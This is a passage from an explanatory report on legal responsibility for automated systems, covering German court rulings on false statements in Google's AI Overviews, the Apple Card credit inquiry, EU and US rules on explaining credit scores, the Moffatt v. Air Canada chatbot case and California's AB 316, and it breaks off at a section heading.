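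The publishers then sought a preliminary injunction, a fast order that a court can make before a full trial. Google's defence, as Munich Regional Court I recounts it, had several parts:

- It was only a search engine that displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only on obvious violations, and the complaint had not shown one.
- Customers really had complained online about the publisher, including about subscriptions they had paid for and not received.
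- Machine learning had since revised the text, and the Overview in question no longer appeared.

On 28 May 2026 the court ruled largely for the publishers. Google must not repeat most of the claims, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court treated Google as a direct disturber because the Overview was Google's own statement.

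### The court's three grounds

PPC Land (2026) identifies three main arguments in the judgment. The court first noted that an Overview does more than list links or short extracts. In this case it answered a question with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that the linked pages did not contain, and gave advice. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court concluded that Google was responsible for what the AI produced.

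The judges gave more weight to the content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious company or claimed that they kept switching between the two names. The connection appeared only in the Overview, so the argument that Google had merely passed on what others had written failed, at least for the most damaging claims.

The court's last reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had no remedy against anybody. They had no claim against the law firm, because its article was about somebody else. They would also have had no claim against Google if it had to act only on obvious violations, because this one became clear only after a careful check.

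This is close to Matthias's responsibility gap, but the Munich judges saw the prospect of such a gap as a reason to hold the company responsible. The two positions are compatible, because Matthias asked whether it is fair to blame someone, while the court only had to decide who must stop the harm. The court did not find that Google had been careless.

Google told Munich Regional Court I that the text had changed, but the court noted that Overviews vary from search to search and that Google could not rule out the same claims coming back. It therefore treated the system's unpredictability as a reason to issue the order. The court also held Google responsible for the statement as its own, but gave Google's interest in free speech less weight than usual because an AI's opinion is the result of an algorithm and does not express anybody's conviction.

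### "Users can check"

Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary comes from other websites and know not to trust AI blindly. If so, nobody would mistake an Overview for Google's own opinion, and anyone in doubt could check the sources.

The court replied that checking would not have revealed a source for the false connection, since there was none. It also held that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if others can disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The judges wrote that an Overview is complete in itself and that this one had given readers no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

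Google offers Overviews to save people the trouble of reading several pages, but it told the court that people know they must still read those pages. Both can be true of different users, but a publisher loses business if even a modest share of readers stop at the summary.

The court did not settle how much Google must do before anyone complains. It raised the possibility of requiring a check only after a notice, but noted that Google had received notices and had not compared the Overview with its sources. Google could have made this comparison without contacting the linked pages' authors, so the court saw no need to limit Google's duty to obvious violations.

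| Feature | Whose content it is | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| List of links (Federal Court, 2018) | The linked sites' | After a specific notice of an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete (Federal Court, 2013) | Google's | Normally once it learns of a possible violation |
| AI Overview (Munich, 2026) | Google's | Notice may not be necessary, and the violation need not be obvious |

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is a preliminary order, based on sworn statements and documents instead of a full trial, and it awards no damages. The judges held that anonymous reviews were not enough to prove Google's claims about the publisher, but they did not find that the publisher treated its subscribers well. They also rejected part of the application. For example, they refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection agency, because the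 publishers had not shown that the claim was false.

Google announced an appeal. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Connor (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company invests heavily in quality so that "the vast majority" of Overviews are accurate. Cooper and colleagues imagined the same defence, based on average accuracy, for a tumour detector. Google's claim may be true, but it does not help the publisher. The ruling was not final at that point, although Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force. No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

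### A different answer from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to how Google answered requests for "fragrance twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. Overviews and the answers in AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask follow-up questions, named brands whose trademarks the company was entitled to defend, then listed sellers of imitations with links to their websites. Advertisements for such products sometimes appeared above the text.

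The company argued that Google was using the trademarks itself, since it had developed and trained the AI, decided which pages to index and placed the answers above the ordinary results. The Berlin judges rejected the application. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and makes it part of its own commercial communication, and the judges held that Google does neither.

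| | Munich, 28 May 2026 | Berlin, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False claims about a publisher | Brand names in lists of perfume imitations |
| Main law applied | Protection of a company's reputation | EU trademark law |
| Who shapes the answer | Google, which alone can influence the algorithms | The websites whose information fits the query |
| What users understand | A complete statement that they have no reason to check | A new format for search results, with no content of Google's own |
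| Outcome | Google must stop most of the claims | Google wins |

The outcomes can be reconciled. The Munich Overview contained a false claim that appeared in none of its sources, while nobody told the Berlin court that the imitations did not exist. Trademark law also applies a different test, since a newspaper that prints a list of cheap perfumes is the author of the list but is not selling perfume merely by printing it. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), both cases nevertheless raise the same underlying issue of when a platform has to treat an AI's output as its own statement.

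On that issue the Berlin reasoning is less convincing. The judges wrote that an answer depends exclusively on which published information matches the query according to patterns the AI has recognised. Yet in their summary of the facts, they mention that the AI also follows the system's instructions for summarising pages. Google does not choose each sentence, but it chooses the model, the instructions and the answer's place on the page. The court was more convincing when it noted that nothing suggested Google favoured its advertisers. Trivago lost because of evidence of that kind, which the perfume company did not have.

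heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes an earlier case in Frankfurt that also failed. A group of doctors had complained that an Overview described a surgical procedure wrongly and cost them visitors. They relied on competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. Nobody had accused the doctors of anything, so they could not bring the kind of claim that succeeded in Munich.

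### A doctor with the wrong conviction

A third regional court has since followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports the case of a doctor and former professor at a university hospital. On 28 August 2026 a colleague told him what AI Mode showed for searches combining his name with the German word for a suspension from work. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

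The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it did not change its position after a letter from his lawyer on 15 September. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen ordered Google to stop. The judges held that Google was responsible because it provides the AI search, and that it could easily have checked the complaint. They wrote that entering the doctor's objections into Google's own AI would have produced the answer that the statements were false.

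That may be too optimistic about language models, which can also agree with a complaint that is wrong. But besides the AI, Google had the sources and a precise description of the error to go on. Even if nobody at Google foresaw the original mix-up, the company decided to leave the answer as it was.

### What judgments reveal about design and belief

These cases provide different amounts of evidence about how the systems work. The Australian court had Trivago's data and learned that payments influenced the ranking. The European Commission could compare the rules for rivals with the rules for Google. The German courts did not need to know why the AI confused two publishers or two professors, so they did not investigate. The cause might have been a design choice, such as a weak check of summaries against their sources, or an error that no reasonable test would have caught. The German rulings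 establish who has to stop a false statement, but not how much blame anyone deserves for it.

They would also do little to help the woman who wrote post B. A low rank is not a false statement about her, and she has no figure like Trivago's 66.8 percent. She would need a law that her platform had broken and a way to make the platform disclose its records.

The judgments don't establish what the public believes. Courts often ask what a reasonable user would understand, but judges usually answer from their own impressions. The Munich court decided that readers have no reason to doubt an AI Overview, while the Berlin court decided that users know Google is not creating content of its own. Neither court cited a survey. Researchers could show people a false Overview and ask whether they blame Google, the AI or the linked websites. The answers might differ from both courts' assumptions.

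Cases that reach judgment are also unusual, like the failures that reach the press. If Google had corrected the doctor's entry on the day he complained, the case would never have reached the Aachen court. Court records contain few harms too small for anyone to sue over. The loss from Trivago's ranking comes to about 53 cents for each of the 57 million clicks. Hardly any traveller would have gone to court for that, and most had no way of knowing they had lost anything until the regulator obtained the data.

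## Credit: the Apple Card inquiry and the law on automated scores

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in the United States in August 2019. Some women got much lower credit limits than their husbands, and many people concluded that an algorithm was discriminating against women. Unlike Trivago's users, applicants could see at once that something looked wrong. As in the Trivago case, a regulator obtained the data and could check whether the suspicion was correct.

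### Twenty times his wife's limit

The dispute began on 7 November 2019 with a series of tweets by David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer. Telford (2019), in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, quotes one about his wife, Jamie: "Apple's black box algorithm thinks I deserve 20x the credit limit she does." The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score. When they complained, customer service representatives repeatedly assured them there was no discrimination, citing the algorithm. Hansson replied on Twitter that the representatives' intentions didn't matter, only what the algorithm did, and that "what it does is discriminate."

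Dozens of people described similar experiences. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. Goldman Sachs answered that it assessed each applicant individually and did not consider gender. Within days, it looked again at the two wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped its six-month wait for appeals.

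The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for more than a year. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of disparate treatment, in which a lender deliberately uses a characteristic such as sex, or of disparate impact, which requires no intent.

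### What the regression compared

The department used regression, a standard method for comparing people who differ in several ways at once. A simplified version for credit limits might look like this:

limit = *a* + *b* × credit score + *c* × income + *d* × debts + *g* × woman

The variable in the last term is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *g* that best fit the applications, and *g* then estimates how much more or less credit a woman gets than a man with the same score, income and debts. If Goldman Sachs had lowered women's limits because they were women, *g* would have been clearly negative.

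According to the department, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. With so many applicants, that is good evidence against a general penalty for being a woman. But the department did not publish its formula, the characteristics it adjusted for or its margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how small a difference it could have detected.

A regression of this kind can also miss unfairness in the characteristics themselves. In this invented example, a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to everybody with a long credit history and $2,000 to everybody with a short one:

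| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history, limit $10,000 | 70 | 40 |
| Short credit history, limit $2,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Average limit | $7,600 | $5,200 |

Women's limits are $2,400 lower on average, but men and women with the same credit history get the same limit, so *g* is zero once the regression adjusts for history. Whether the bank's rule is fair depends on why the histories differ. Suppose some couples repay a mortgage together but only the husband's name is on the loan. The husband's record then shows years of reliable payments that the wife's doesn't, although she may be just as reliable.

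An investigator could test for this by checking who repaid. If women with short histories default less often than men with similarly short ones, the bank is underestimating the women's creditworthiness. Telford quotes Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, as saying that women are better credit risks than men when income and other factors are equal. If he is right, a lender that treats identical records identically will still give women less credit than their risk justifies. The New York report compares lending decisions but not later repayments.

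Averages can also hide a serious error that affects few people. If half of the 400,000 applicants were women and a faulty rule cut the credit limits of 200 of them by $5,000 each, women's average limit would fall by only $5. The department partly addressed this risk by asking Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. The explanations seemed consistent with the bank's credit policy, but they came from the bank itself, and victims of a rare error might not have known they had reason to complain.

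The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate old inequalities. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans until the borrower's next wage, usually don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. Borrowing from them can therefore lower a customer's credit score but rarely raises it. The department also said that finding no unlawful discrimination by one bank did not mean everyone had equal access to credit. Most people who complained about Apple Card could borrow easily elsewhere, so their results surprised them.

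### Who misjudged the cause

Hansson directed his complaint at Apple and called the algorithm Apple's, but Goldman Sachs employees had set the credit policy, and the bank made the lending decisions and managed customer service. Apple had encouraged the mistake by advertising the card as "created by Apple, not a bank".

Wozniak was more careful, noting that some people blamed Goldman Sachs, but he thought Apple should share the responsibility because it was so closely involved. The inquiry's findings partly support his view. Apple attracted the customers, and for a few months it gave the bank the purchase histories of some applicants who had little or no credit history and would otherwise have been refused. Goldman Sachs set limits of up to $2,500 for those it accepted, then ended the programme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate. This does not mean Apple chose Jamie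 Hansson's limit, but Apple could reasonably have been expected to explain a product it had promoted as its own.

Many complainants also assumed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit limit, which the department called a common misconception. Lenders look at each person's own record, and the spouses' records usually differed. In some couples, one person had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. People who attributed the resulting difference in limits to sex discrimination made an error in the opposite direction, because they mistook an ordinary result for prejudice.

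The mistake was understandable, because the limits differed by a factor of 20, nobody had given the couple a reason, and the bank looked as if it was admitting an error when it raised the limit after bad publicity. The report does not explain the Hanssons' individual limits, or why a second review produced equal ones if the original decisions had followed the bank's policy.

The representatives who cited the algorithm to rule out discrimination gave a bad reason for a conclusion that the inquiry later supported. Software can discriminate even without data on an applicant's sex, as Amazon's hiring program did. Their answer presented the process as neutral without explaining the result, which comes close to agency laundering, although they may have had no better explanation to offer.

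When the department asked about the discrimination complaints it had received, Goldman Sachs could identify the factors behind each decision, such as the applicant's income, missed payments or share of available credit already used. The "black box" was therefore less opaque to the bank than Hansson supposed. The technology did not prevent the bank from giving customers an explanation much earlier, and its failure to do so was a choice about customer service.

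The department found other failures. In its rush to meet a launch date, the bank seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by their credit limits. It made them wait six months to appeal, although it reviewed a limit within days once the press took an interest. Apple Card also did not let customers add a spouse as an authorised user, so spouses who both wanted to use one had to apply separately. This gave couples two limits to compare, though the policy had nothing to do with predicting who would repay.

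Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of how the bank sets credit terms. In June 2020 they also started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying off overdue debts, and a card once they complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The Hanssons' complaint was about a low limit, which the programme was not designed to address.

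The department wrote that lenders had to give reasons only when they refused credit, so Goldman Sachs owed no explanation to a customer it had accepted on disappointing terms. But American rules also require reasons when a lender refuses to increase a credit limit, and Telford reports that Jamie Hansson was denied an increase. If she had formally applied for one, the bank may have owed her specific reasons. The department's report does not discuss this possibility.

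### When one company scores and another decides

Goldman Sachs made its own lending decisions, but many lenders buy a score from another company. The lender and the scoring company can then each refer a rejected customer to the other. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with such a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to pay their debts.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

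OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. He rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but people affected by such decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

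If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get that information from anybody. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU treated this gap as a reason to interpret the law more broadly, as the Munich judges later did when they held Google responsible for its AI Overview.

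The court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court held that it was broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
- **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

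The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which lenders "draw strongly". This would seem to hold even if a bank employee signs the refusal, since the court applied the test to the score itself. SCHUFA could therefore no longer avoid its duties by pointing out that the lender had refused the customer.

The argument depends heavily on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, observes that whether a score was a decision was far from obvious, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks did. If a lender gives a score little weight, the score may fall outside the ruling. A scoring company might therefore claim that its clients exercise more judgment than they do, and a customer would need evidence of how often a low score leads to refusal.

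Credit scoring could still be lawful after the ruling, because Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The case returned to the Wiesbaden court, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether German law allowed SCHUFA's scoring. Its judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

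### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The CJEU had established that a scoring company may owe an explanation, but it had not said what a good explanation would contain. That question arose in a case about a mobile phone contract in Austria costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused the customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk.

Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had told her enough. She went to court again, and an expert there proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her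 for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step in the calculation does not satisfy this duty, because hardly anyone could understand either.

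The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell a customer that she would have qualified if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She could then correct a wrong address or object that moving house has little to do with paying a phone bill. She would also learn much more than she would from "the algorithm refused you", without having to understand the formula.

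Such an explanation is useful only if it is true. The CJEU therefore required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the favourable one it had sent her. It also held that a complex calculation does not release a company from its duty to explain.

A company can still invoke trade secrecy, but it can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the customer's rights. It must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA had also cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell OQ the weights it used.

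### Specific reasons in the United States

American law handles the gap between companies differently, by placing the duty on the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. The Act's rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers.

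The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) summarises a lender's duty to give reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and must be the main factors the lender actually considered. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

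A lender therefore cannot give "the algorithm turned you down" as its reason, any more than it could give "our manager turned you down". But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of her car was a main reason, the lender must say so in the notice, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
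| Who owes the explanation | The company that makes the automated decision, which may be the scoring company | The lender |
| What triggers it | An automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A refusal or other adverse action, with or without software |
| What it must contain | Which data the company used and how | The specific main reasons, but not how they affected the result |

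In the same guidance, the CFPB said that lenders may not use models so complex that they cannot give those reasons accurately. It said that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. A lender that used a second program to estimate why the model had refused somebody also had to be able to check the estimate's accuracy.

The CFPB told lenders that if they could not explain a machine's results, they should not have chosen it. This reverses Matthias's argument that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's unpredictable results.

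A year later, in September 2023, the bureau released guidance on vague reasons (Federal Register, 2024). Lenders often use the bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. The bureau said that ticking the nearest item was not enough if the real reason was something else. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believed that people in her profession earned little.

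The guidance also gave an example involving spending data. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged in 2008 that the card company CompuCredit reduced people's credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB said that a lender using such data probably could not give "purchasing history" as its reason. It would need to give details such as the type of shop or what the customer had bought. Otherwise, the customer might think she had spent too much, when the lender had objected to where she shopped.

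### Whether the guidance still stands

Neither document is in force in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, after a change of administration, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the bureau's guidance only interpreted. The bureau has since amended Regulation B, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists changes to other parts: the rules on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A lender that tells an applicant only that she failed to reach its required score is still breaking the rule.

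Lenders may nevertheless feel less pressure to comply. The bureau no longer tells them that they may not use a model they cannot explain, so an applicant's lawyer would have to persuade a court that the duty to give accurate reasons rules out such models. The argument is strong because the rules contain no exception for complicated software. The NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But an applicant who receives a vague notice may never learn that she has a case.

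### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

A separate change affects lenders whose software treats one group worse without anybody intending it. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless the lender could justify it. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the test, and the change took effect on 21 July.

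The bureau argues that the statute never allowed disparate impact claims. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reads the ban on discriminating "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics as covering a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions. The old regulation cited the statute's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, NCLC objects that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact claims for 50 years, and connects the change to President Trump's April 2025 order telling agencies to stop enforcing such rules. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

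Without an effects test, it matters much more whether a bad result came from a person's intention or from a model. A lender that picks a variable because it tracks race is still discriminating deliberately, but someone has to prove that was the reason. If nobody at the company thought about race and the model found the pattern by itself, the lender may now have a complete defense to a claim under the federal credit statute. People are also less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, so lenders that use models could face less public anger as well as less legal liability.

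The rule also weakens lenders' incentive to compare their results for different groups. Under the effects test, a lender that never made the comparison risked liability for a disparity it hadn't noticed. If only intention matters, a comparison that reveals a disparity could create evidence against the lender, because leaving the disparity uncorrected would look deliberate.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington over the rule on 27 May 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Both sides in that case are due to file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court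 appears to have ruled by early December, so the new rule applies for now.

Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. It says the court's conservative majority may agree with the CFPB, because the statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. The bureau acknowledges that its rule doesn't change the federal Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact. A mortgage applicant may therefore still be able to bring a disparate impact claim when a credit card applicant in the same state cannot.

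### Earnest's college variable

Massachusetts had already pursued a lender over its models. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), sets out the allegations, which no court has tested.

Earnest's model used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a college fail to repay their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit record could get different results because other borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. According to the attorney general's office, this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants for one of Earnest's products more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms.

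The case shows the weakness of a regression that adjusts for everything the lender considers. An examiner who compared only applicants from colleges with the same default rate might have found no difference between racial groups, because the comparison would have removed the effect of the default rate. The examiner has to decide whether the lender should be using that rate before choosing what to adjust for. Investigators in the New York inquiry faced a similar decision about credit histories, which the law lets lenders consider.

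Earnest also allegedly had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. An applicant would have seen a refusal whether it came from this rule or from a model, but the rule can be explained without a theory of what a model learned. Someone at the company had decided that people with a certain status should not get a loan, and the software applied that decision.

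The attorney general's office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its staff and failed to test the models for disparate impact. If so, blaming the models would have hidden the role of the employees whose decisions were used to train them. The office said Earnest also sent inaccurate refusal notices, so applicants could not tell why they had been turned down.

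Campbell did not need a special law on AI because the case relied on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on federal fair lending law (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). The settlement was an "assurance of discontinuance", which the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order. Earnest agreed to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state.

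The new federal rule would make it harder to bring Equal Credit Opportunity Act claims in such a case. Massachusetts could still use its own consumer protection law against a similar lender. Borrowers in states with weaker laws have more to lose if the courts uphold the CFPB's rule.

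## Laws and rulings against the defence that the AI acted alone

Goldman Sachs's representatives cited the algorithm to customers who suspected discrimination, and Google told the Munich judges that it only displayed other people's information. Neither company argued in court that the software itself was to blame. Air Canada came closer to that argument in a dispute over a refund, and California has since passed a law against using it as a defence.

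### A chatbot's advice about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page saying that Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip.

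Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two flights and applied for the discount on 17 November. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A customer wins such a claim if a company that owed her a duty of care carelessly gave her false or misleading information, and she lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

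Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's interpretation of a brief argument, but later accounts attribute it to Air Canada. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, quotes a BBC article that does so. Taken literally, Air Canada's argument would also have excused the airline for wrong advice from its human staff, so the argument had little to do with AI.

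Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right information by following the link. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another or to check one against the other. The Munich court later gave Google a similar answer about its AI Overviews.

The decision is famous but has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody established whether it used a language model or replies an employee had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not examine how it had tested the chatbot.

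Moffatt won partly because the evidence was simple, with a screenshot showing what the chatbot had written. Air Canada relied on contract terms it never produced and offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline (an adverse inference) and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

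### What California's law forbids

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced the bill AB 316 in January 2025. The governor signed it in October, and it has applied since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It contains a definition, one prohibition and a list of what the prohibition does not affect.

| Part of the statute | Effect |
|---|---|
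| AI is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Covers many kinds of system, including ranking and lending models |
| The defendant "developed, modified, or used" the AI | Covers the maker, a company that adapts the system, and whoever uses it |
| Someone alleges that the AI harmed the plaintiff | The rule applies from the start of the case, before anyone has proved the harm |
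| The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" | Rules out the argument that the machine acted alone |
| Other defences remain, including evidence on causation and foreseeability | The defendant may argue that something else caused the harm, or that nobody could reasonably have expected it |
| Evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity" remains | The defendant may blame another company, a user or the plaintiff |

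According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the law covers everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models. A fixed rule, such as Earnest's automatic refusal of some immigrants, may fall outside the law's definition of AI because it infers nothing, but a lender could hardly claim that such a rule had acted on its own.

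California forbids defendants from arguing that "the AI did this by itself" but permits them to argue that "we could not have foreseen that the AI would do this", even though both arguments rely on much the same facts. The legislature's explanation is inconsistent. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), written just before the final vote, describes the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably as one the bill "seeks to foreclose", but also reports that defendants may still present evidence on foreseeability.

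A judge will probably let a company show what its tests could and could not have revealed, because the statute expressly preserves that evidence. But the company could not then argue that the AI is responsible instead.

### A crash at a road closure

The California Assembly's analysis illustrates the law with an invented company, XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for self-driving cars. XYZ advertises extensive testing, but to save money it skipped several safety protocols and did not properly check how the software handles construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data, and the car accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian.

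To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian has to prove that XYZ owed her a duty of care and neglected it, and that this caused her injuries. XYZ might make any of these arguments in reply:

| XYZ's argument | Allowed? | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decided to accelerate, so XYZ did not cause the crash | No | None |
| The brakes had failed, so the car would have hit her anyway | Yes, on causation | Depends on the state of the car |
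| Nobody could have expected the software to meet such a closure | Yes, on foreseeability | Weak, because road closures are common |
| The carmaker should have fitted a manual override | Yes, on the fault of others | Could shift part of the fault to the carmaker |
| The pedestrian stepped into the road without looking | Yes, on the fault of others | Could reduce her compensation |

Losing the first argument makes little difference to XYZ here, because people at the company decided to skip the tests. If XYZ had run every recommended test and the software had failed in a way no engineer had seen before, the company still could not blame the AI, but it could argue that it had been careful and that the failure was unforeseeable. If the jury agreed, the pedestrian would lose her negligence claim. She might still win under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay without proof of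 carelessness.

AB 316 therefore doesn't settle the case that worried Matthias, in which a machine does harm that nobody could have predicted. The law stops the company from blaming the machine but doesn't require it to pay damages.

It also does not determine who gets the blame instead. XYZ may still blame the carmaker or the pedestrian. Mock jurors who learned that an AI could not be at fault sometimes shifted its share of the blame to the victim or the user, an effect that Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage.

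### Whether California needed the law

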